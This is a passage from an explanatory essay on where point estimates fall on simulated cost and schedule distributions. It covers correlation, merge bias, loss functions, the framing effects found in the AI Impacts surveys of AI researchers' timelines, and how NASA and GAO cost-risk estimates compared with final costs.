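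If the ten items were perfectly correlated, every draw would put all of them at the same percentile. The total would then be ten times a single lognormal, and the sum of medians would be at its 50th percentile. The table's values for the uncorrelated and half-correlated cases use the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation, while the last row is exact.

| Correlation between logs | Median total ($ millions) | 90% interval | Rank of sum of modes (3.7) | Rank of sum of medians (10) | Rank of sum of means (16.5) |
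|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2 | 7.9–29.3 | 0.02% | 15% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 3.6–42.7 | 5% | 39% | 65% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.9–51.8 | 16% | 50% | 69% |

The mean total is $16.5 million in every row. Crovelli (1985) found the same pattern in *Comparative study of aggregations under different dependency assumptions* when adding up estimates of undiscovered oil in the world's basins. He compared four assumptions, from all basins being dependent to all being independent. The mean stayed the same, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile narrowed as the dependence fell.

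Correlation between the parts of a cost also moves the total's median and higher percentiles in opposite directions. Bauer (2018), in *To Monte Carlo or Not to Monte Carlo*, estimates the cost of an invented hardware and software project at several levels of correlation. One of his methods fits a lognormal to the total's mean and variance, much as Fenton–Wilkinson does. With this method, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.7 lowers the 50th percentile from $7.71 million to $7.69 million and raises the 80th from $8.44 million to $8.61 million. His Monte Carlo simulation shows the same trends. The median barely moves because the project's standard deviation is only 11–14% of its mean.

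### Why percentiles do not add

The 80th percentiles of separate items add up to the 80th percentile of their total only if high costs always occur together. US government agencies often require an 80th-percentile estimate for each programme, and Cincotta's *The Percentile Problem* describes how, under certain assumptions, this puts the total budget for a portfolio at roughly the 98th percentile. Six independent programmes with normally distributed costs and equal spreads would produce that figure. The margins add up in full, as they do when cautious inputs are multiplied together, but the spread of the total grows only with the square root of the number of items. The total budget is therefore 0.84 × √6, or 2.06, standard deviations above the median.

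Skewed items, such as those in the planner's project, behave differently. Their ten 80th percentiles add up to $23.2 million, which is only the 85th percentile of the total, and their ten 90th percentiles add up to $36 million, which is the 98th. Overruns and underruns partly cancel, which makes the sum of high percentiles too cautious, but the long right tails push the whole distribution of the total upwards. These effects offset each other at about the 76th percentile. Adding percentiles understates the same percentile of the total below that point and overstates it above.

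Cincotta acknowledges that the costs of most programmes are not independent, but argues that an analyst who doesn't know how two of them are related should assume independence, because this favours neither positive nor negative correlation. But the assumption has a large effect on percentiles. In the table above, moving from a correlation of 0.5 to independence cuts the top of the 90% interval from $42.7 million to $29.3 million. If the analyst has reason to expect some positive correlation, for example because the programmes share suppliers, assuming none would make the portfolio look safer than it is.

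### Waiting for the slowest task

Suppose two independent tasks each have a 50% chance of finishing by 1 June, and the next step needs both. The chance that both finish by then is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. A run with every parameter set to its median would give 1 June as the date for the next step, since both tasks finish that day, but 1 June is the 25th percentile of the Monte Carlo distribution for that date. In general, if task i has probability Fᵢ(t) of finishing by time t, the probability that k independent tasks have all finished by then is F₁(t) × F₂(t) × … × Fₖ(t).

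When parallel tasks must all finish before the next step, a plan built on single durations misses a delay called merge bias. If F is the probability that one task has finished by a given time, the probability that k identical, independent tasks have all finished is Fᵏ. The median finish is where Fᵏ = 0.5, or F = 0.5^(1/k), which is above the 50th percentile of each task's own duration. The table assumes that each task has a median duration of ten weeks and a lognormal σ of 0.3.

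| Parallel tasks | Chance that all finish within 10 weeks | Percentile of each task needed for a 50% chance overall | Median finish (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50th | 10.0 |
| 2 | 25% | 71st | 11.8 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 79th | 12.8 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 87th | 14.0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 93rd | 15.7 |

Right-skewed durations make the delay longer, but a project can run late without them. If the durations were symmetric around ten weeks, two tasks would still have only a 25% chance of both finishing within ten weeks. Finishing one task early doesn't help the project if it still has to wait for the other.

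GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both finish on time is 36%, and adding a third such test lowers the chance for all of them to 22%. It also describes a real schedule for building a US Coast Guard cutter, in which 57 tasks fed into one critical milestone. If these tasks were independent and each had a 99% chance of being on time, the milestone would have only a 56% chance of being met on time.

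Correlation reduces merge bias. If the logs of two durations are jointly normal, the chance that both tasks finish by their shared median date is 25% with no correlation, 33% with a correlation of 0.5, and 50% with perfect correlation. Merge bias is also smaller when the tasks have different medians. If the second task has a median of seven weeks instead of ten, it has an 88% chance of finishing within ten weeks, so the ten-week plan has a rank of 44%. GAO lists the spare time before a milestone as one determinant of the bias, along with the number of merging paths and the risk on each.

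The direction is reversed for the smaller of two quantities, where the median-parameter run comes out above the median. Suppose the number of computers a data centre can run is limited by both its supply of chips and its supply of electricity, and each supply independently has a 50% chance of being enough for 100,000 computers. The median-parameter run gives 100,000, but the centre has only a 25% chance of reaching that number because it needs enough of both. The figure is therefore at the 75th percentile of capacity. If both supplies are growing and the forecast is of when capacity will reach 100,000, the result is the later of the dates when each supply becomes sufficient, and the median-parameter run is at the 25th percentile. Both forecasts are optimistic, because higher capacity and an earlier date are both favourable.

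If an event needs only one of two independent routes to succeed, its date is the earlier of the two routes' dates. When both routes have the same median date, there is a 75% chance that at least one has succeeded by then, so the median-parameter run gives a date later than the event's median date.

### Distance divided by growth rate

Many forecasts of a date divide the remaining distance by the speed of progress. Suppose a technology has to double in performance eight times, and the median growth rate is two doublings a year. A run at the median rate gives four years. If only the rate is uncertain, this is exactly the median time, because the technology takes less than four years whenever the rate is above two. Žliobaitė and Khokhlov chose to predict median travel times partly for this reason, since dividing a route's length by its median time gives its median speed.

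The mean is much less stable. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and four doublings a year. The median time is still four years, but the mean is infinite. A draw with 0.01 doublings a year takes 800 years, and such draws are rare, but not rare enough to keep the mean finite. Times between 10 and 100 years add 4.6 years to the mean, times between 100 and 1,000 years add another 4.6, and every further tenfold range adds the same amount. A simulation would still produce a finite mean, but it would depend heavily on the slowest few draws. If the rate could only be between one and three doublings a year, the mean would be 4.4 years.

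When the distance is uncertain too, the median-parameter run still gives the median forecast if distance and rate are independent lognormals. This can also hold without symmetry. Lévy shows that the ratio of two independent positive quantities with the same distribution always has a median of 1. In other cases, the median-parameter run misses the median by varying amounts. One of his examples divides two gamma-distributed quantities with medians in the ratio 2.421, and the median of their ratio is 2.414. The larger figure has a rank of 50.1%, so the rule still works for practical purposes. The miss is larger if the technology's distance has a σ of 0.5 and its rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 3.2 doublings a year. The four-year figure then has a rank of 47%.

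### Feedback loops and caps

A feedback loop lets an output influence one of its own inputs. Suppose each unit of progress leads to a further r units, which lead to r² units, and so on. If r is below 1, an initial gain b grows to b/(1 − r). If only r is uncertain, the median-parameter run stays at the 50th percentile, because a higher r always gives a higher total. Feedback still stretches the upper tail, since raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the total from 2b to 10b. The formula has the same form as distance divided by rate, with 1 − r as the rate, so the median-parameter run can move off the 50th percentile when b is uncertain too. If b has a σ of 0.5 and r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, that run is again at the 47th percentile.

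A feedback that slows progress brings the outputs closer together but doesn't necessarily change their order. If the feedback is strong enough to reverse the order of some outputs, the model is no longer monotone, and the run with median parameters could have almost any rank. This might happen if very fast progress led governments to impose restrictions that more than cancelled it out.

A cap on the output changes the mean but not the ranks of figures below the cap. In the model with rates between zero and four, recording every time above 100 years as 100 years would give a mean of 9.8 years, and a cap of 1,000 years would give a mean of 14.4. The median is four years in both cases. If the cap is lower than the result of the median-parameter run, the run gives the cap, and its rank becomes 100% because no draw can be higher.

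### Branches and events that never happen

Some models contain an either-or branch, such as whether a new method works. A deterministic run follows only one branch, usually the likelier one. Suppose the method has a 60% chance of working. If it works, a product will take a median of five years, and if it doesn't, a median of 20 years, with a lognormal σ of 0.5 in both cases. The deterministic run gives five years. About half of the draws in which the method works are at or below five years, but almost none of the others are, so the deterministic result is at the 30th percentile of all the draws. The median of all the draws is 7.8 years.

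A small change in the branch probability can make the deterministic run's result jump. If the chance that the method works fell from 51% to 49%, the result would rise from 5 to 20 years and its rank from 26% to 74%. The simulated median would rise only from 9.7 to 10.3 years. But few draws are close to ten years, so neither the median nor the deterministic run describes a typical outcome.

In other models, the event never happens in some draws. These draws have no date, but they count towards percentile ranks as if their date were later than any other. If 20% of draws have no date and the median-parameter run gives the median date of the rest, that date's rank among all draws is 50% × 0.8 = 40%. The median of all draws is then the 62.5th percentile of the draws with dates, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. If more than half the draws have no date, no date has a rank of 50%.

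How the software handles draws in which the technology never arrives can also change the result. Suppose the technology needs eight doublings, and its growth rate is normally distributed with a mean of two doublings a year and a standard deviation of one, so that 2.3% of draws have a negative rate. If the modeller counts these draws as never arriving, four years is at the 50th percentile. If she deletes them, it is at the 51st. If she doesn't notice them, the program divides eight by a negative rate, gets a date in the past and sorts it ahead of all the others, which puts four years at the 52nd. The differences would be much larger if 20% or 30% of draws had negative rates.

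The share of draws in which an event never happens also grows with each uncertain condition the event requires. If an event needs two independent conditions that each have a 70% chance of ever being met, a run that assumes the likelier outcome for each will produce a date. But the event happens in only 49% of the draws, so even the latest possible date would fall below the 50th percentile.

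## What people mean by a best guess

An analyst who asks for a best guess rarely says which kind of error would do the most harm. The mode, median and mean are each the best answer under a different penalty for being wrong.

### The penalty decides the guess

Suppose a commuter has noted how late her train was on ten days. It was on time on four days, 5 minutes late on three, 10 minutes late on two and 45 minutes late on one. She has to estimate tomorrow's delay as a single number, using only these ten days.

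| Guess (minutes late) | Chance of being exactly right | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mode) | 40% | 8.0 | 230 |
| 5 (median) | 30% | 7.0 | 175 |
| 8 (mean) | 0% | 8.2 | 166 |

If only an exact answer counts, she should guess 0. If each minute of error adds the same penalty, she should guess 5. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the 45-minute day raises her best guess to 8, although the train has never been 8 minutes late. *Mean, Median and Mode from a Decision Perspective* (Holt and Scariano, 2009) turns this idea into a classroom activity that scores predictions with a "return function".

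The reasoning also works for continuous quantities. With an absolute penalty, raising the guess by a dollar adds a dollar of error when the truth is lower and removes a dollar when it is higher, so the best guess is the median, where the two are equally likely. With a squared penalty, the expected penalty for guessing a is the variance plus (mean − a)², which is smallest when a is the mean. With an all-or-nothing penalty, a guess has to count as right if it is within some small margin of the truth, and the best guess approaches the mode as that margin shrinks.

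Real penalties are often lopsided. If a dollar of overrun hurts a manager three times as much as a dollar of unspent budget, her best guess should be the 75th percentile, which leaves a one-in-four chance of an overrun.

The most likely value also depends on the scale. The analyst planning a training run said that $2.00 was the most likely price per chip-hour. On a dollar scale, that makes it the mode of her lognormal, at the 38th percentile, but on a log scale the peak is at the median. If she thinks about prices in percentages, she may have meant $2.00 as the middle of her range. If she meant both inputs that way and chose her distributions to match, her $2.8 million estimate would be at the 50th percentile instead of the 34th.

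A point estimate can also mix these meanings when different people supply its inputs. If an engineer supplies the mode for the chip-hours and an accountant supplies the mean price, the product is $3.2 million, which is at the 46th percentile of the analyst's distribution.

### Estimating the centre of a skewed sample

Psychologists have tested how well people find the mode, median and mean when the penalty or the question is explicit. In *Mode, Median, and Mean as Optimal Strategies*, Peterson and Miller (1964) had people predict numbers from a skewed distribution under different penalties. Their predictions came close to the mode and the median when those were the best answers, but were too close to the median when the mean was best.

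Later work found errors in other directions. In *Estimating averages from distributions of tone durations*, participants heard tones of varying length and judged the average against a set of comparison durations. When everyone had the same set, the estimates leaned towards the long tail of a skewed distribution, even among people who had heard only one distribution. In another experiment, where the comparison durations came from the percentiles of each distribution, participants judged the average of the positively skewed distribution accurately but underestimated the averages of the distributions with larger means. The choice of comparison durations therefore changed the direction of the error.

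Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) propose a "naïve sampling model" of how people arrive at a single number. In this model, people store individual values instead of a summary of the whole distribution, and when asked for an estimate, they recall a few values and work from those. With an added rule for values that participants recognised, the model predicted the data from four experiments better than the alternative, in which people build up a detailed picture of the distribution. Participants sometimes guessed values that they knew, when questioned, were the least likely to occur. Averaging a few memories can easily produce such a guess. If deliveries take either about two days or about ten, the average of a few remembered deliveries could be six days, which almost never happens.

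Small samples would also explain why estimates of the mean of a skewed distribution can be too low. A lognormal quantity with a median of 1 and a σ of 1 has a mean of 1.65, at the 69th percentile. The average of four randomly recalled values is typically about 1.4 (by the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation), at the 63rd percentile, because four values often include none from the long tail.

These experiments tested people on numbers presented in a laboratory. A specialist building a cost model has time to look up data, check it, and plot a distribution before choosing a figure. She may also have inherited the figure from a budget, or know what answer her client hopes for. The experiments therefore can't show whether her inputs are means, medians or modes, but they do show that people asked for "the average" may not give the mean.

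### Intervals that are too narrow

In experiments with general-knowledge questions, people's 90% intervals have contained the truth closer to 50% of the time, an error about as large as Britton and colleagues warned of. Alpert and Raiffa, in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), asked students for ranges that should have missed the truth about 2% of the time. The ranges missed it more than 40% of the time, and feedback roughly halved that rate. Soll and Klayman, in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), found that intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. If errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval that narrow contains the truth only 49% of the time.

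Sampling from memory could produce this error as well. Someone who recalled four independent values and gave the lowest and highest as a range would cover only 60% of the distribution on average.

Converting these findings into percentile ranks requires assuming that the intervals are correctly centred. If they contain the truth half the time, a quarter of outcomes fall above the upper end, so the stated 95th percentile is really the 75th. If errors are also normal on the scale in use (the log scale for a lognormal), the true standard deviation is 1.645/0.674, or about 2.4, times the stated one. Dividing any other stated percentile's distance from the centre, in stated standard deviations, by 2.4 gives its distance in true standard deviations, and hence its true rank. The table applies this to the analyst's model, assuming both inputs are equally overconfident.

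| Stated 90% intervals that contain the truth | Real rank of a stated 95th percentile | Real rank of a stated 80th percentile | Real rank of the analyst's $2.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| 80% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 70% | 85% | 70% | 39% |
| 50% | 75% | 63% | 43% |

Overconfidence brings every rank closer to 50%. The analyst's point estimate therefore looks better in the last row than in the first, while her cautious figures look worse. She thought there was a 5% chance of spending more than $6.7 million, but in the last row the chance is 25%. This holds if her medians are right and she keeps the $2.8 million she first quoted, instead of taking new modes from wider distributions.

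An interval can also be in the wrong place. If half of the outcomes are inside it, 40% above and 10% below, its upper end is only the 60th percentile. Coverage alone can't reveal this, so when checking old forecasts it helps to count the misses on each side separately.

It is less clear how far to widen a specialist's interval. Soll and Klayman found that the degree of overconfidence depended heavily on how they asked for the interval and on the subject matter. GAO's figure for expert ranges, 60 to 85 percent, is closer to what a cost model involves. If the range is correctly centred, that figure would put its upper end between the 80th and 93rd percentiles. A correction based on trivia questions might therefore be too large for a cost engineer, or too small for someone forecasting a technology that doesn't exist yet, who has little feedback to learn from.

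### Asking for a year or for a probability

Even when people are asked for a median, their answers depend on how the question is put. The clearest evidence about AI comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

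Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and had to say how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half received fixed years and had to give the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the median answers before any curve-fitting:

| Probability given | Median answer (years) | Years given | Median answer (probability) |
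|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 30% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 50% |

A date 20 years away is thus at the 50th percentile in one group and the 30th in the other. After fitting and pooling the answers, Grace and colleagues found a 50% chance within 17 years for the first group and 34 years for the second. Similar gaps appeared throughout the survey. Adamczewski notes that the median forecast for the automation of retail sales jobs was a 50% chance by 2043 in the group given fixed years. In the other group, about 85% of answers put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier.

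AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the different answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each person saw only one version throughout, to reduce confusion. Nobody therefore had to reconcile the two sets of answers, as a modeller would have to do before entering a single distribution. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate and give them equal weight.

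How the event was described mattered even more. Other respondents were asked when all occupations would become fully automatable. Their pooled 50% date was 2116, compared with 2047 for all tasks, although the two events are hard to tell apart. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have read the questions differently, or that thinking about specific jobs first may have changed their expectations. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cite the survey. Seven quoted either date, and six of those gave only the date for tasks.

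### From individual answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution for positive quantities, to each person's three answers. They then averaged the probabilities from all the fitted curves for each future year. The published date of 2047 is the year when this average reaches 50%, so it may not be anyone's own median.

A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through three points. Grace and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability, which treats a miss of five percentage points the same near 50% as near 99%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gammas with flexible curves that match all three points, but this hardly changed the pooled result.

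The method of pooling makes a bigger difference. Suppose three researchers put the chance of an event by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, and the chance by 2080 at 30%, 95% and 100%. The mean rises from 35% to 75%, and the median from 10% to 95%. Adamczewski also found that the mean of the survey responses gives higher chances than the median in early years and lower chances in late ones. The mean therefore spreads the pooled forecast over a longer period, because it treats disagreement between people as uncertainty about the date.

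Averaging the years would be worse. For the 90% question about high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000 years. Grace and colleagues had coded answers such as "never" as 100 million years, which probably accounts for most of that mean. This coding didn't distort their results, because they averaged probabilities.

Adamczewski prefers to combine the questions about tasks and occupations and take the median probability, though he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. His pooled probability reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The year 2047 is the 50th percentile of the published curve for tasks but just under the 20th percentile of his, even though both curves come from the same survey. He also shows that the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

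Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI but not, as far as anyone knows, in forecasting. The respondents also never saw the curves fitted to their answers. Specialists who build a quantitative model can see what their assumptions imply and revise them, so the framing effect may not be the same size for them. The specialists' own forecasts, and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, are more direct evidence.

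The latest edition is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042, and the date for all occupations from 2116 to 2098. The five-year shift is much smaller than the 17-year gap between the two versions of the question in 2023. But if the effect of wording stays about the same from one edition to the next, the direction of change is easier to trust than either date. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

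## Where cost estimates fall on simulated cost curves

The researchers who told AI Impacts when they expected machines to match human workers may wait decades to learn how accurate they were. Cost engineers find out sooner, because the final cost of a bridge or spacecraft is eventually known. If analysts simulated the cost beforehand, they can see where the final cost falls on their curve.

### From PERT to cost-risk analysis

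Engineers knew by the early 1950s that adding up point estimates causes problems. *How to Make Your Point Estimate Look Like a Cost-Risk Analysis* (Book, 2004) traces this knowledge to a 1952 French article by R. Giguet and G. Morlat on systematic errors in cost estimates for public works.

Project planners faced the same problem with dates. The US Navy developed PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique) for its Polaris missile, and the method appeared in print in 1959. Planners gave each task an optimistic duration a, a most likely duration m and a pessimistic duration b. They took (a + 4m + b)/6 as the mean and (b − a)/6 as the standard deviation. They added the means and variances along the longest path through the project, then used a normal curve to find the chance of finishing by a given date.

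Suppose four tasks follow one another, and each has an optimistic duration (a) of 4 weeks, a most likely duration (m) of 5 weeks and a pessimistic duration (b) of 10 weeks. The most likely durations add up to 20 weeks, but the means add up to 22.7 weeks, with a standard deviation of 2 weeks for the total. A planner who promised to finish in 20 weeks would have about a 9% chance of doing so.

PERT avoided the mistake of adding modes, but it considered only one path. Critics in the early 1960s pointed out that this made its dates too early wherever parallel paths met, an error known as merge bias. By 1963, operations researchers were proposing Monte Carlo simulation of the whole network, so that any path could be the longest.

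### Book's case against adding most-likely costs

Cost estimators changed more slowly. According to Book, until well into the 1990s they added up the most likely cost of each item in a programme and often presented the total as the programme's most likely cost. He argues that it wasn't, and that the chance of delivering a programme for that amount was typically between 20% and 30%. A manager couldn't use the figure to set a budget without knowing that chance.

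Book's range depends on how strongly the items' costs are correlated. He models each cost with a triangular distribution whose peak is a third of the way from the lowest cost to the highest. For ten such items of equal size, the sum of the most likely costs is at about the 4th percentile of the total cost if the items are independent, and at roughly the 24th if each pair has a correlation of 0.5. So his range fits programmes whose items' costs tend to rise together. He gives reasons to expect this, for example that a technical problem with a radar can add weight, which raises the cost of the power supply and the platform that carries it.

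For estimators who have no time for a simulation, Book offers a shortcut. They assume that their point estimate is at the 25th percentile of a triangle of this shape, then use past projects to choose the ratio of the highest cost to the lowest. A table of multipliers gives every other percentile. His example is an invented launch system with three phases:

| Phase | Point estimate ($ millions) | Highest cost ÷ lowest | 50th percentile | 80th percentile |
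|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 23.0 | 3 | 27.0 | 33.2 |
| Software | 16.4 | 8 | 21.6 | 29.6 |
| Testing | 8.5 | 2 | 9.4 | 10.8 |

Placing the point estimates at the 25th percentile is an assumption here, so the results are not evidence of where estimates really fall. The assumption also can't usually hold for both the individual phases and the total. If the three phases are independent, the sum of the point estimates, $48.0 million, is at about the 13th percentile of the total. It would be at the 25th only if the phases were perfectly correlated.

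### GAO's procedure

GAO's *Survey of Step 9*, a checklist for the uncertainty stage of a cost estimate, does not set a percentile for the point estimate. Estimators give each cost a distribution, account for correlation, and simulate the total. They then find the "cumulative probability associated with the point estimate", which is its percentile rank. The contingency is the money that must be added to the point estimate to reach the confidence level management wants.

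In GAO's example S-curve, the point estimate of $825,000 is at about the 40th percentile. A budget at the 50th percentile ($908,000) includes $83,000 of contingency. A lognormal distribution fitted to the curve's 50th and 70th percentiles gives the point estimate a similar rank, the 39th percentile, with a standard deviation of 0.36 in log cost.

A point estimate's percentile also depends on which risks the analyst includes. GAO's unmanned-aircraft programme has a point estimate of $2.47 billion, which is at about the 15th percentile when the analyst puts a range around each cost. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers* simulates the same programme from a list of risks. Each draw randomly selects which risks occur and multiplies the costs they affect by random factors. Late or defective material, for instance, has an 80% chance of occurring and raises costs by up to 30%. In this simulation,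 $2.47 billion has about a 1% chance of being enough, and the 80th percentile is $3.08 billion.

The original estimate ranks so low because it assumed that none of the four risks GAO lists for the air vehicle would occur. If those risks are independent, only about 10% of draws include none of them.

### Percentiles for a whole portfolio

An agency with several programmes has to choose a percentile at which to budget each one. In *The Percentile Problem*, Cincotta works backwards from the portfolio's total cost. The analyst models any known relationships between programmes, treats the programmes as otherwise independent, and simulates the cost of the whole portfolio, then looks for the percentile at which each programme should budget so that the budgets add up to the portfolio's 80th percentile.

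If n programmes have normally distributed costs with equal spread and a correlation of ρ between each pair, budgeting each one at a confidence level of Φ(0.84 × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)) gives an 80% chance that their total cost stays within the combined budget.

| Number of programmes | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63rd | 70th | 74th | 80th |
| 20 | 57th | 67th | 73rd | 80th |

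Correlation matters more than the number of programmes, and skewness matters too. The formula gives the 60th percentile for ten independent programmes with normal costs, while the corresponding figure for the planner's ten lognormal items with a σ of 1 is about the 78th.

The method relies on the portfolio effect, in which savings on some programmes pay for overruns on others. Smart (2017), in *The Portfolio Effect And The Free Lunch*, argues that this effect is more myth than fact. One reason to doubt it is that some cost distributions have heavy right tails. Smart (2010) compares four distributions that all have a 70th percentile of $600, so a rule that funds every programme at its 70th percentile would treat them the same. Their 90th percentiles are $750 for a normal distribution, $770 for a triangular one, $1,070 for a lognormal and $5,880 for a Pareto, which has a very heavy tail. Savings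 on several ordinary programmes could cover an overrun on the lognormal one, but probably not a severe overrun on the Pareto one.

### Final costs compared with the curves

If simulated cost curves are sound, about one project in ten should cost more than the 90th percentile of its curve. Christian Smart, the analyst who questioned the portfolio effect, checked ten projects that had a cost-risk analysis. Acquisition Talk's *Why are analysts complicit in cost and schedule growth?* (2020) quotes his report that eight of them exceeded the 90th percentile. If the curves were sound and the projects independent, the chance of eight or more doing so would be about four in ten million. The sample is small, and projects that attract attention may be more likely to have overrun, but selection would have to be extreme to explain this result. Smart has seen the same pattern in schedules, although the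 record there is shorter.

NASA uses simulation on a larger scale. According to NASA OIG, the agency's inspector general, NASA began probabilistic estimating in 2006 and formally adopted a joint cost and schedule confidence level, or JCL, in 2009. NASA (2012) defines the JCL as the probability that a project will meet both its cost target and its finish date. A 70% JCL therefore implies at least a 70% chance of meeting the cost target alone. If the two targets were independent and equally likely to be met, each would need about an 84% chance.

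GAO's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration's Schedule Management Handbook* explains that projects should plan and budget at a 70% JCL and that managers must justify and document anything lower. Bitten and Hunt (2017), in *Assessing the Impact of Confidence Levels in Funding and Budgeting NASA Science*, put NASA's earlier budgets at about the 20% level, the bottom of Book's range. Under the newer policy, the project receives enough money for the 50% level, and headquarters holds in reserve the additional amount needed to reach the 70% level. On the cost curve in GAO's example, the project would manage $908,000 and headquarters would hold another $188,000.

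Bitten and Hunt simulated a mixed portfolio of missions under different policies. They counted how often a mission would exceed its budget by more than 15% of its development cost, a threshold based on the one at which NASA must notify Congress. When missions had their whole budget from the start, 76% of those budgeted at the 20% level passed this threshold, compared with 23% of those budgeted at the 70% level. These results assume that the cost curves are right.

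NASA told GAO that average growth in development costs had fallen from 45% in the early 2000s to less than 2% under the JCL policy, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Finds Little To Cheer About in Annual Assessment of NASA's Major*. But projects budgeted at a true 70th percentile should cost less than their baselines on average. If their cost curves had the same shape as the one in GAO's example, the average final cost would be about 12% below the baseline.

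A count of individual missions gives a more direct test. *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy* (Prince 2019) lists 13 missions with a JCL, and seven of them cost more than their original agency baselines. If every baseline had been at the 70% level, no more than about four should have done so, and the chance of seven or more would be about 6%. The largest overrun was on the Mars Science Laboratory, the Curiosity rover mission, which cost more than twice its baseline. Its listed baseline is identical to the project's own earlier estimate, so it may never have been a 70% figure. Without that mission the count is six of 12, and the chance of six or more would be about 12%. Another table in the presentation, with different final costs and a slightly different set of missions, also has about half of them above the baseline.

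Prince also compares final development costs with the estimates that project teams made at the preliminary design stage, before NASA added reserves to reach the 50% and 70% levels. Eleven of the same 13 missions exceeded these estimates, so only 15% finished at or below them. That share is lower than Book's range but compatible with it in such a small sample. Costs grew by an average of 28.0%, compared with 27.5% for missions without a JCL, so the policy doesn't appear to have made the project teams' estimates more accurate. If it has improved NASA's record against its baselines, the added reserves are the more likely explanation.

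GAO's *NASA* (2026), its latest annual assessment of NASA's major projects, found that only three of the 18 projects in development reported new cost overruns over the year, for a total of $501.4 million. The portfolio's cumulative overrun rose from $4.4 billion to nearly $4.7 billion, of which the Orion crew capsule accounts for about $3.5 billion.

These annual figures can't show whether 70% of projects will meet their baselines, because most of the projects are unfinished and new ones rarely overrun in their first year. NASA was also reviewing the estimates for five of its six Artemis lunar projects. Four projects completed development during the assessment. One, the IMAP space probe, launched early and within its development budget. The other three were two and a half to four years later than their original baselines, so they missed the joint target regardless of cost.

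### A low estimate or a bad curve

A project may overrun because its point estimate was set too low on an accurate cost curve, which can be remedied by choosing a higher percentile. But if the curve itself is wrong, an estimate at the higher percentile won't provide the stated probability of staying within budget.

A simulated cost curve can be too narrow or in the wrong place. The table shows how these two errors differ, using the lognormal fitted to GAO's example. In the second row, the simulated median is right, but the true log standard deviation is twice the simulated one. In the third row, the width is right, but true costs are 25% higher than simulated.

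| True costs | Real rank of $825,000 (point estimate) | Real rank of $1,096,000 (stated 70th) | Real rank of $1,438,000 (stated 90th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 39% | 70% | 90% |
| Twice the spread | 45% | 60% | 74% |
| 25% higher | 19% | 46% | 75% |
| Both | 33% | 48% | 63% |

A curve whose only error is being too narrow, like the overconfident intervals people give in experiments, makes a low point estimate look riskier than it is, while a curve that is too low makes every estimate look safer than it is. These errors are almost impossible to tell apart by counting the projects that exceed the stated 90th percentile, so analysts also need to check how many finish below the stated median.

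Smart's ten projects suggest that the cost curves are too low and perhaps too narrow. If the median is right, fewer than half of projects should exceed the stated 90th percentile, however wide the true distribution is. Even if each project had a 50% chance of exceeding it, eight or more out of ten would do so only about 5% of the time. NASA's baselines are harder to interpret. About 46% of Prince's missions finished at or below them, close to the 46% in the third row, but 13 missions are too few to rule out the 60% in the second.

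### When savings get spent

The usual simulation adds up the sampled costs, so a cheap item in a draw offsets an expensive one. Kujawski, Alvaro and Edwards, in *Incorporating Psychological Influences in Probabilistic Cost Analysis*, object that real projects rarely work this way. They adopt the principle "Money Allocated Is Money Spent" from a study at Lockheed. Managers who could finish under budget spend the remaining money on something else, while those who overrun pass the extra cost on to the project.

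In its strict form, this principle replaces each item's cost with the larger of its cost and its budget. The effect on the total resembles merge bias, in which finishing one task early doesn't help if another is late. Suppose a project has ten items with independent, normally distributed costs, each with a mean of $1 million and a standard deviation of $0.3 million. If managers return all their savings, the project costs $10 million on average, whatever their budgets. The table compares this with a project in which they return none.

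| Budget for each item | Sum of budgets ($ millions) | Chance of staying within the sum if savings are pooled | Chance if savings are spent | Average cost if savings are spent ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0 | 50% | 0.1% | 11.2 |
| 80th percentile | 12.5 | 99.6% | 11% | 12.9 |

With median budgets, the project stays within $10 million only if all ten items stay within their budgets, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰. The project would need about $11.7 million for an 80% chance of success, compared with $10.8 million if managers pooled their savings. The distribution of the total cost is also narrower, because no item can cost less than its budget. Failing to pool savings would therefore make an ordinary simulated curve too low rather than too narrow, which could explain part of what Smart found.

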